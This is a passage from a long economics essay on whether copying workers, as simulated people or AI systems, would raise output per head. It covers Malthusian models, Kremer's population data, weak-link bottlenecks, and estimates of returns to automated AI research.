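Doubling the technology level multiplies both population and output by eight. Halving the upkeep also multiplies the population by eight, but output rises only fourfold, so output per head falls by half. This happens because lower upkeep makes it worth creating copies who add very little. Even the weak reading fails here, although total output has grown by as much as 14-fold.

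An owner who paid the copies no wages and gave them only their upkeep would stop copying at the same number, because the next copy would consume more than it added to output. If the copies instead shared the land equally and paid no rent, each would receive the average output, and copying would continue until that average fell to half a unit.

The result requires s to be above zero. With no fixed input, the last copy adds as much as the first, so copying never reaches a natural stop. When s is small, the population grows much larger before copying stops. It reaches 2.4 times its original size with s at one third, 357 times with s at 10%, and about 376,000 times with s at 5%.

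### Most of history at a steady income

For most of history, people seem to have lived in roughly this kind of economy, with births in place of copying. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Kremer builds this into his model of the very long run by assuming that population grows when income per head is above some steady level and shrinks when it is below. That level is the income at which families, given their customs, just replace themselves, and it can be above what they need to survive.

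Income can stay at that level only if technology improves just enough to offset the crowding, which means that A rises in proportion to N^s. Substituting this into the idea equation gives a population whose growth rate is proportional to

N^(λ − s × β).

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than s × β. The same condition determined whether output per head would keep rising when society bought copies out of its savings. In that economy, population lagged behind technology and people became more productive. Here population keeps up, so the same improvements in technology make population grow faster while income per head stays the same.

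Kremer's population estimates begin with 125,000 people in one million BC and reach 4 million by 10,000 BC. Over the whole record, population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, his results ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the years included and the weight given to the long early periods. All of these values are above zero, so growth accelerated.

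The end of the last ice age provides a rough experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If ideas come from people, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions, which started with more people. Because better technology raised population and not income, those regions should have become more densely populated than the smaller ones.

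| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

The five regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times.

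Five regions are still a very small sample, and big continents have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's model also predicts the order of the regions better than the size of the differences between them. When he fits the model to the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density.

### Steady acceleration or separate jumps

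David Roodman did a similar exercise with total output in Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The output series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, which is Kremer's 4 million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of subsistence income. Whoever compiled these figures largely assumed that early incomes were flat, so the figures cannot prove it. Until about 1800, the series mostly tracks population.

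Roodman fitted a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy and on chance. Its central projection is that output becomes infinite in about 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign of instability, not as a forecast. The model fits well over 12,000 years but poorly in recent centuries. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was unusually high given what had come before, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

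In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the early figures can hardly support any curve. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump explains that at least as well as a long acceleration.

One commenter agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them removes evidence against steady acceleration as well as for it. The commenter added that growth since 1500, where the data are better, rose more gradually than it would have in a few separate jumps. Roodman, also replying under Garfinkel's post, objected that Garfinkel had tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. Acceleration requires only that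 the growth rate rise in proportion to the economy's size raised to some exponent above zero. Roodman estimates that exponent at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. While output and population moved together, the exponent equalled λ − s × β.

Even if past growth came in separate jumps, another jump could still follow. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a 2000 paper by Hanson that treats history as a sequence of steady growth rates, each far higher than the last, and extrapolates to an economy that doubles every two weeks or less. Karnofsky concludes in the note that losing the historical pattern would weaken the case for explosive growth only somewhat, because the theoretical argument would remain. That seems right. The dispute matters less for output per head, because population growth absorbed most of the gains before 1800 whether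 they came smoothly or in bursts.

### Why people became richer

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended the population curve and announced, apparently as a joke, that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Roodman, population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Kremer's explanation has two stages. First, technology improved faster as the population grew, until families could not have children fast enough to absorb all the gains and income began to rise slowly. Then, above a certain income, people had fewer children. Kremer mentions several possible reasons. Raising a child takes time, which costs more when wages are high, especially if women's wages rise relative to men's. Parents may also prefer to educate a few children well, and the flow of support between generations may change.

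Economists call this change the demographic transition. It ended the acceleration by breaking the loop that Karnofsky expects a duplicator to restore. A copy needs no childhood, schooling or parental time, so most of the reasons Kremer gives for people having fewer children would not apply to copies.

But the break that ended the acceleration also made people rich. If the duplicator fully restored the old link between economic and population growth, incomes would return to their old steady level. Whether it did would depend on how fast people could be copied. In a 1999 message, *Re: Uploaded memories*, Hanson wrote that for thousands of years the economy took about 900 years to double, so population could easily keep pace and incomes stayed near subsistence. In recent centuries the economy has doubled roughly every 15 years, faster than people can raise and train children. Hanson expected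 that with copying, population could again grow faster than the economy, even if the economy doubled every year.

The amount the last person adds is proportional to A / N^s, where A is the level of technology and N is the population, so it rises only while A grows faster than N^s. If copying increased the population by 20% a year and s were one third, technology would have to improve by more than 6% a year, compared with the roughly 1.5% a year seen in the US economy.

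### How low wages could go

*If Uploads Come First* describes how this would happen in a labour market. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who runs on a computer and has no strong feelings about having copies. She agrees to a copy if she thinks it would find life worth living on a lawyer's wage, even after repaying a loan for its own brain and body. Each copy reasons the same way, so the wage of contract lawyers falls to the least that any such lawyer will accept, and a large fraction of them are copies of her.

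Almost everyone else could refuse to be copied without changing the outcome, as long as the willing lawyers are too numerous to collude. Hanson also expects the acceptable minimum to fall over time. People content with less will make more copies, and investors will look for them because they are more likely to repay their loans.

*The Age of Em* makes the same argument more concretely. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that wages will fall to near the full cost of the hardware that runs a worker. Hanson told Gizmodo that wages would also include the cost of training, split among the copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job. Most extra pay for talent would disappear, because brilliant workers would be as plentiful as any others. Employers who now economise on lawyers would hire more of them relative to janitors.

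Wages will not necessarily collapse once a machine can do a person's job for the price of some electricity. Trammell shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that this follows only if some input is in short supply. If everything else can expand along with the machines, adding them is like adding people and equipment together, and wages need not fall. The electricity would become expensive because it could now produce so much. If land or some other resource is scarce enough, each additional worker makes the others less productive, and wages fall.

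Wages could also rise for a long time before falling. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models computers that at first take only the jobs they are best at, which makes human workers more valuable in the rest. Later, when computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) likewise expects innovation to support wages for years after AI can do every job. Innovation cannot do so forever, since growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

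The level at which wages stop falling matters as much as the fall itself. In Malthus's account, wages could not stay below what a human needs to live, because people would starve and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. If AI systems or simulated people can do the same work, wages can fall to the cost of running them, which may be much less than the price of a human's food.

### Who receives the output

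Low wages do not mean low incomes for everyone, because somebody owns the land. Suppose the original 100 people own all of it in equal shares and also work for the same wage as the copies.

| | Wage | Output per head | Income per original human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| After copying | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| After copying, if technology doubles | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.2 |
| After copying, if upkeep halves instead | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2.6 |

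Each original is better off after copying in every case, even though the wage and output per head fall. When technology doubles, rent provides 4.7 of each original's 5.2 units. An original with no land would have only the wage. In the last row, that wage is half of what a human needs if human upkeep is still half a unit.

Caplan summed up this division on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that more people bring more ideas and greater prosperity. Caplan and Hanson agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike and that humans would live well from what they owned, but they disagreed about how to describe this outcome. When *The Age of Em* called humans marginalised, Caplan objected on Econlib that people who own most of the world's wealth are not marginal, however little they work. Hanson replied that audiences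 had complained about humans losing their central place in events, even when they understood that humans might own most of the new economy for a while.

For this to help most people, ownership has to be widespread. Hanson suggested in 1994 that people could sell fractions of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds, before those wages fell. Anyone who didn't would face rising prices for whatever was scarce. In the example, the total rent on the same land rises 14-fold when technology doubles, so someone who owns no land must pay 14 times the old rent for a place to live, on a lower wage. Tax revenue could make up the difference. Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, and Trammell notes that heavy taxes on the output of robots would not reduce how much they work.

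Ownership also has to last. Hanson hoped that ordinary humans would be like today's retirees, whom workers do not rob, partly because doing so would endanger institutions everyone relies on. Caplan answered that fast-running ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that a 0.5% chance of each generation seizing human property would add up to about a 40% chance over the year, which implies roughly 100 generations. Hanson conceded that he had offered only a reasonable hope and could say little about what came after the first year or two. Caplan's calculation assumes the same risk in every generation, although institutions that had survived 50 generations might well be safer than new ones. Caplan also thought the danger was small in practice, because he expected employers to copy docile people.

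Society could instead limit copying. In the example, if the population stopped at 237 and technology then doubled, output per head would rise to 1.5 and the wage to one unit, twice the wage under free copying. But an original with an equal share of the land would receive only 2.2 units, compared with 5.2 under free copying. Landowners and people who live by working would probably disagree about the limit, because each additional copy raises rents and lowers wages. A reader on Econlib wondered why anybody would want so many copies, given that people do not make them for pleasure. Landowners would want them for the rent.

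Hanson doubted that limits on copying would hold. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would allow copying, and people elsewhere might copy themselves secretly. Copies of one person could agree to restrict their own numbers, as a firm restricts supply to keep its prices up, but a rival family of copies could undercut them.

A legal minimum wage would also give people a reason to enslave copies, a danger Hanson describes in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. If a copy costs $10 a year to run and the law sets its wage at $10,000, anyone who can keep it working without pay gains $9,990 a year. Hanson's precedent is Russia, where landlords tied peasants to the land when labour was scarce and free workers could have demanded higher pay.

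## Inputs that copies cannot replace

Copying pushes wages down to the cost of a copy's upkeep when copies can do every job and land is scarce. If copies can't do some necessary job, the people who can do it become scarce instead of land, and their wages rise. Output then depends on how quickly those people work, no matter how capable the copies are.

Flesh-and-blood copies could do anything that people do, because society could copy plumbers as easily as chemists. Copies that run on computers would be more limited, since they could draft a contract but couldn't rewire a house without a robot. Both kinds would have to wait for some things, such as the results of a two-year drug trial.

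### When two tasks are both necessary

Suppose 100 people make solar roofs. Each roof takes one person half a year to design and another half a year to install, so together they make 100 roofs a year. A new program then makes designing k times as fast. Each person can now make

2k / (k + 1) roofs a year.

| How many times as fast designing becomes (k) | Roofs per person per year | Share of working time spent installing |
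|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Infinitely fast | 2 | 100% |

Even if designing a roof took no time, output per person would only double, because each roof would still take half a year to install. The weak reading holds because each person makes more roofs than before. But output per person can't exceed two roofs a year, so the strong reading fails once the population has doubled.

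This example assumes that designers can also install roofs. Suppose instead that 50 of the people only design and 50 only install, and that society makes 450 copies of a designer. The 500 designers could design 1,000 roofs a year, but the 50 installers can still install only 100. The population rises from 100 to 550 while output stays the same, so output per head falls from 1 to 0.18. Even if we count only the original humans, output per head doesn't rise, and the income from the same 100 roofs now has to cover the upkeep of 450 more people.

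A sensible society would stop copying designers long before that. Output per head then wouldn't collapse, but the feedback loop would stop, because another designer would add no output to fund the next one.

Economists call tasks such as installation "weak links". Kremer, whose population model appeared earlier, based a theory of economic development on the same idea in another 1993 paper. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Improving the shuttle's other parts would not have saved it.

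### Why spending moves to whatever improves slowest

As designing gets faster, people spend more of their time installing, so further improvements in design matter less. If the speed of designing doubles every year, output grows by 33% in the first year, then by 20%, 11%, 6% and 3%. The speed of designing still doubles in the fifth year, but by then designing takes up very little of people's time. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, in which work that improves slowly takes up a growing share of spending.

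One of the main objections from an economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth was that if AI makes some products much cheaper, people will spend more of their money on other things, and overall growth will fall towards the growth rate of whatever improves slowest. Refrigerators have become cheap, for example, but people don't buy a dozen of them. They spend the money they save on things like holidays and surgery.

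Davidson replied that average world income is only about a sixth of the American average, so output could rise sixfold if everyone else caught up. The reviewer accepted that this could delay the effect, but pointed out that explosive growth would soon make everyone rich. At 30% a year, a sixfold rise takes about seven years. The reviewer also agreed that people might never get enough of some things, such as better health.

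How quickly spending moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily people can use more of one thing in place of another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to other things, people use about σ% more of it relative to those things. When σ is below 1, use rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls, so computing's share of spending falls.

Computing power has become far more abundant, but computers' share of income has fallen. The number of transistors on a chip grew 50 million-fold over roughly half a century. US income per person kept growing by about 2% a year over that period, as it had since 1870 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%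 in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

Computers may be a poor guide to copies, because even the fastest computer used to be able to do only a few kinds of work. But the example shows that a huge increase in one input can leave overall growth almost unchanged.

### How much output rises if AI does all the thinking

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks originally accounted for a share c of spending, output would be multiplied by

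(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. Infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They base this value on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly estimate σ at between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because they include the effect of firms switching whole tasks from workers to machines.

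They then consider all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive AI would raise output by only about 19%.

That figure applies if everyone who used to do this work stays idle. Suppose instead that they are half the workforce, move to the remaining human jobs, and do them as well as the people already there. With no extra machinery, the same model then gives a rise of about 48%, which is much larger but still very small for an infinite supply of thinking.

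If there were ten AI copies for every human, and the copies counted as people, output per head would fall by more than 85% even with the larger gain, and the weak reading would fail. Output per original human would still rise by 48%.

The humans who did the remaining work could benefit from this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating that part can make the rest of their time more valuable. Jones expects ride-hailing drivers to fare worse, because AI may take over all of their tasks.

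### Why the last few tasks matter most

So far we have assumed that the set of tasks machines can do is fixed. Suppose instead that production requires 100 tasks, each taking the same amount of human time, and that machines gradually take them over and do them instantly at no cost.

| Tasks that people still do | Output per person |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 |
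| 0 | No limit from human work |

Automating the first 50 of 100 human tasks doubles output, and so does automating one of the last two. An economy could therefore automate half of its remaining human tasks every 35 years and grow by a steady 2% a year without an explosion, even when machines do nearly everything.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, reaches this kind of result. In a passage that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, it finds that growth can stay steady "even with nearly complete automation", and that the same bottlenecks can prevent an explosion when AI automates research. Jones and Tonetti note that the paper also allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. Automating the last 1% of tasks can therefore affect growth more than automating the first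 99%.

Automating new tasks seems to have been important historically. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in technology between then and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did, but with less and less effect.

The estimate depends on data from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. Their main calculation implies that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If firms actually automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

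### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the future. In their model, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at their past rate across private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past trends continue | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
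|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | Nearly 10% a year in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential work always requires people |

These figures come from a version of the paper dated March 2026. By the time Jones gave the talk in May, projected growth for 2040 in the faster case had risen to 13%. The model treats AI as capital and divides output by the number of humans, so the whole table concerns output per human.

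If some work always requires people, growth in both versions eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at that work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. But when past trends continue, it takes about 75 years to tell from the growth figures whether such work exists.

Suppose that some human work always remains but shrinks towards nothing as a share of all tasks. Jones and Tonetti show that whether growth explodes then depends on a single number, which is roughly

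(0.5 + 1.43x) / 3.

Here x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5 is people's own yearly improvement, the 1.43 comes from setting σ at 0.3, and the 3 is the economy's starting growth rate. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. Their estimate of x for private business is 1.7%, which gives a result just below 1. In the faster version, x is 4% and the result is about 2.

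The dividing line is about 1.75% a year, so the first version only narrowly avoids an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's method of measuring past automation is barely precise enough to distinguish 1.7% from 1.8%. Weak links are therefore much better evidence that an explosion would be slow than that it would never happen.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. The timing of automation also explains part of it. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, thinks machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones considers, and mainly for that reason expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

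### When copies can do the physical work too

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that past computers are the wrong comparison. He points out that doubling a country's population adds workers of every kind, and that output at least doubles once the country has built enough equipment for them. Japan is rich despite having many people and few natural resources per person.

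Computers have increased the supply of only some kinds of work. They replaced the clerks who did calculations by hand, and society now does billions of times as much arithmetic, but it had no use for a billion times as many clerks. Shulman estimates that doubling computing has increased the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to do everything people do.

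In the solar roof example, this means the copies also control robots that install roofs. Other robots can build those robots, as well as the factories and power stations. Shulman expects the machine economy to be able to copy all its parts within months, since some living things copy themselves in days. If it doubled every six months, it would grow about a million-fold in ten years, unless energy or some other fixed resource ran short first.

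People may still want other people to do some jobs. The reviewer of Davidson's report doubted that AI could improve a massage or a restaurant meal much, and guessed that people would pay extra for goods made slowly by hand. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly notes that baristas in Washington earn far more than the average worker in India, even though machines can already pour coffee.

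Shulman disagrees. When asked about nannies, he described a robot that was available day and night, had learned from millions of children and never lost its temper. He thought most parents would not work all day to pay for a human who did a worse job. This seems convincing for work that people value for its results, but less so for a friend's company or a live football match. A biological duplicator avoids most of the problem, because its copies are human and could give massages or play football.

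If Shulman's argument is right, the bottleneck disappears, but doubling people, robots and factories together leaves output per head unchanged. A productivity explosion requires new ideas even on the weak reading.

### Using the extra output to remove bottlenecks

Higher output can also pay for removing bottlenecks. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes if this feedback and the feedback between research fields together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simpler version of this condition, in which each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

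An AI system that designs a better battery might directly return only 60 cents per dollar invested. But if the battery makes robots cheaper, and cheaper robots build more chips, the total return might eventually exceed a dollar.

In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth heads towards infinity at a fixed date. This is surprising, because in many earlier examples the unautomated work held back output. Here, automating 5% is enough to create a feedback loop in which better software increases output, which then pays for more research.

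Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is very uncertain, and it is close to what Jones and Tonetti's model implies about x. Both models allow weak links and an explosion, but they assume very different speeds of automation. The singularity also requires ideas to spread and factories to expand without a minimum delay, which is unlikely given Ord's generation times.

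More money can't remove every bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues agree that higher output can pay for more computing power and data, but they distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy uses. If copies improve only at narrow tasks, they become like the 500 designers and produce less extra output to spend on removing the other bottlenecks.

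### Work that waits for people and organisations

A technology can work for decades before people and organisations make full use of it. In the Stanford talk, Jones notes that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. Self-driving cars, another of Jones's examples, are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

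Copies that write software could face similar delays. However fast they work, a company still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. In a paper with the same title as the talk, Jones similarly argues that computers can do enormous calculations very quickly, but people doing research must still decide which ones to do and which hypothesis to test.

Conversable Economist lists organisational and political change as possible weak links. If so, copies could be plentiful while the companies and governments that might use them take years to reorganise.

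*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a century of technological progress within a decade. According to the paper, if technology moved ten times as fast and people did not, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have their own timetables. The US drug regulator did not hold a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' notice.

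Competition could shorten some of these delays. Shulman expects companies run entirely by AI systems to be faster and cheaper than companies that wait for human decisions, and to drive the slower ones out of business. A new firm staffed by copies of one person would have no old habits to change, but it would still need planning permission, customers and perhaps a court to settle disputes, and those might move at human speed.

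The weak reading can fail for as long as a delay lasts. Suppose 100 people make 100 units a year and add 100 copies, whose work will be useful only after five years of testing and approvals. Output per person falls from 1 unit a year to 0.5. If each person's upkeep is also 0.5 units a year, the 200 of them use up everything the originals make, and nothing is left for making more copies during those five years.

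## More copies and better copies in AI research

AI research has fewer of these delays than most work. The researchers can be copies of an AI model, most of their work happens on computers, and they can often test ideas quickly. They also produce cheaper or better versions of the model they are copies of. A developer that automated its own research would have the closest real equivalent to a duplicator whose copies spend all their time improving it.

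Whether population or productivity rises more depends on whether the copies mainly become cheaper or better.

### A labour explosion

Suppose a developer's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. If the researchers find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run 2,000 of them, each as able as before. Ord expresses this as

AI labour = C × A,

where C is computing power and A, in this section, is the efficiency of the software. An efficiency gain is therefore a gain in population.

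Putting C × A in place of the number of researchers in the idea equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

If C stays fixed, doubling efficiency (A) doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes growth 41% faster. If β is instead 3, as in the US economy, each doubling cuts the growth rate by three quarters.

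The duplicator economy accelerated even with a β of 3, because people's output paid for more copies. But with a fixed stock of chips, new copies can only come from efficiency gains.

Several recent models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, use this equation. Ord points out that they describe a "labour explosion", because the copies never become more intelligent. He treats such models as a rough lower bound, since developers could also work on making the copies more intelligent.

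Chan and colleagues apply the same equation to better copies. They assume that when training becomes twice as efficient, the resulting model is worth twice as many researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and it is open to the earlier objection that perhaps no number of novices can equal one outstanding researcher.

### What research effort has achieved so far

Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the "returns to research", is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated it for language models and computer vision (software that recognises images). Tadepalli compares their results with estimates by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024).

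| Software | Estimated by | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

The ratio for the whole US economy is about a third, so research on AI software seems to have had much higher returns than research in general. But only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

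Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If AI did all AI research and nothing else limited progress, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take four and a half months, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. By then a doubling would take about two weeks, although training a new model can take three months or more.

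That tenfold speed-up requires about 370 times as many copies. We can measure a copy's output by how much it adds to efficiency in a year. Efficiency would be 370 times as high and growing ten times as fast, so the copies together would add 3,700 times as much as at the start, or ten times as much each. The weak reading of the claim holds, but the strong reading fails because 10 is less than 370. The strong reading would hold only if λ exceeded β by more than 1, the same condition the duplicator economy failed to meet.

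A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. That would be surprising for copies of one model, which tend to have similar ideas. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would not accelerate.

Chan and colleagues give other reasons to distrust the estimates. Developers' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth. Ho and Whitfill counted only people who published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these could raise the estimated returns.

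### Why a lab needs both numbers and ability

The equation for a labour explosion assumes that AI can already do every research task. Tadepalli drops that assumption and separates two kinds of progress. "Efficiency" is how much work a given amount of computing power does on tasks that AI can handle. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can handle, with each task weighted by the time it takes a person.

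The table below gives the research output of a lab with 100 human researchers as a multiple of what the humans would produce alone. The figures are calculated from Tadepalli's formula, using Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 for σ, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another.

| AI labour available | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
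| Equal to 100 researchers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal to 1,000 researchers | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| Equal to 10,000 researchers | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |

In the top row, greater capability adds nothing because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. The lab has the equivalent of 200 researchers however many tasks AI can do. In the first column, more AI labour soon stops helping because half the tasks still need people. Even unlimited AI labour would raise output only 5.9-fold, for the same reason that infinitely fast roof designers could only double the number of roofs.

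Efficiency therefore works like population growth, and capability determines how much of the work that population can do. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed numbers of humans and chips, efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough, and more of one cannot make up for too little of the other. When the total research done so far doubles, efficiency must more than double, and so must the ceiling that the remaining human tasks put on research (5.9 in the first column).

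Tadepalli turns these conditions into ratios of yearly growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort).

Both ratios must be above 1. The exponents λ and β don't appear because past growth rates already reflect how much researchers overlapped and how hard ideas were to find.

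#### Measuring the two returns

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to a weighted average of four estimates. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.86 and 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

The four estimates differ widely. The most heavily weighted one, based on the falling price of running open models, is 3.2-fold progress a year. Another, which includes only improvements that help models of every size, is a total gain of 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. Returns would be 1.36 using only the first estimate and 0.1 using only the second.

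The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If the leading companies draw on everyone's ideas, that growth rate may be the better one to use, and it would raise the estimated efficiency returns above 4.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from "time horizons", a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training.

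Tadepalli uses the time people take on METR's test tasks to convert time horizons into the share of research AI can do. The pattern suggests that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to humans, which gives capability returns of 3.45. This step depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while a research project can last for months.

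Because all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them.

| | Main estimate | Range in 95% of simulations | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions together | | | 49% |

Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, meaning that they met both conditions. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The inputs came from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The result also depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

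Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. This doesn't show whether the main constraint is the number of copies or their quality, because Tadepalli's measure of efficiency also includes better work on the same task. A model that writes better code at the same cost counts the same way as one that writes adequate code at a lower cost.

Treating quality and quantity as interchangeable is fairly reasonable for fixing bugs, since ten adequate workers can fix more bugs than one excellent worker can. It is less reasonable for choosing what to research, where one excellent choice may be worth more than ten adequate ones. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better judgement about research than any human.

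### What one more point of capability is worth

Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, once AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. One point is a small step, roughly the difference between Anthropic's successive AI models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

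Their calculation follows the loop backwards from a one-point gain:

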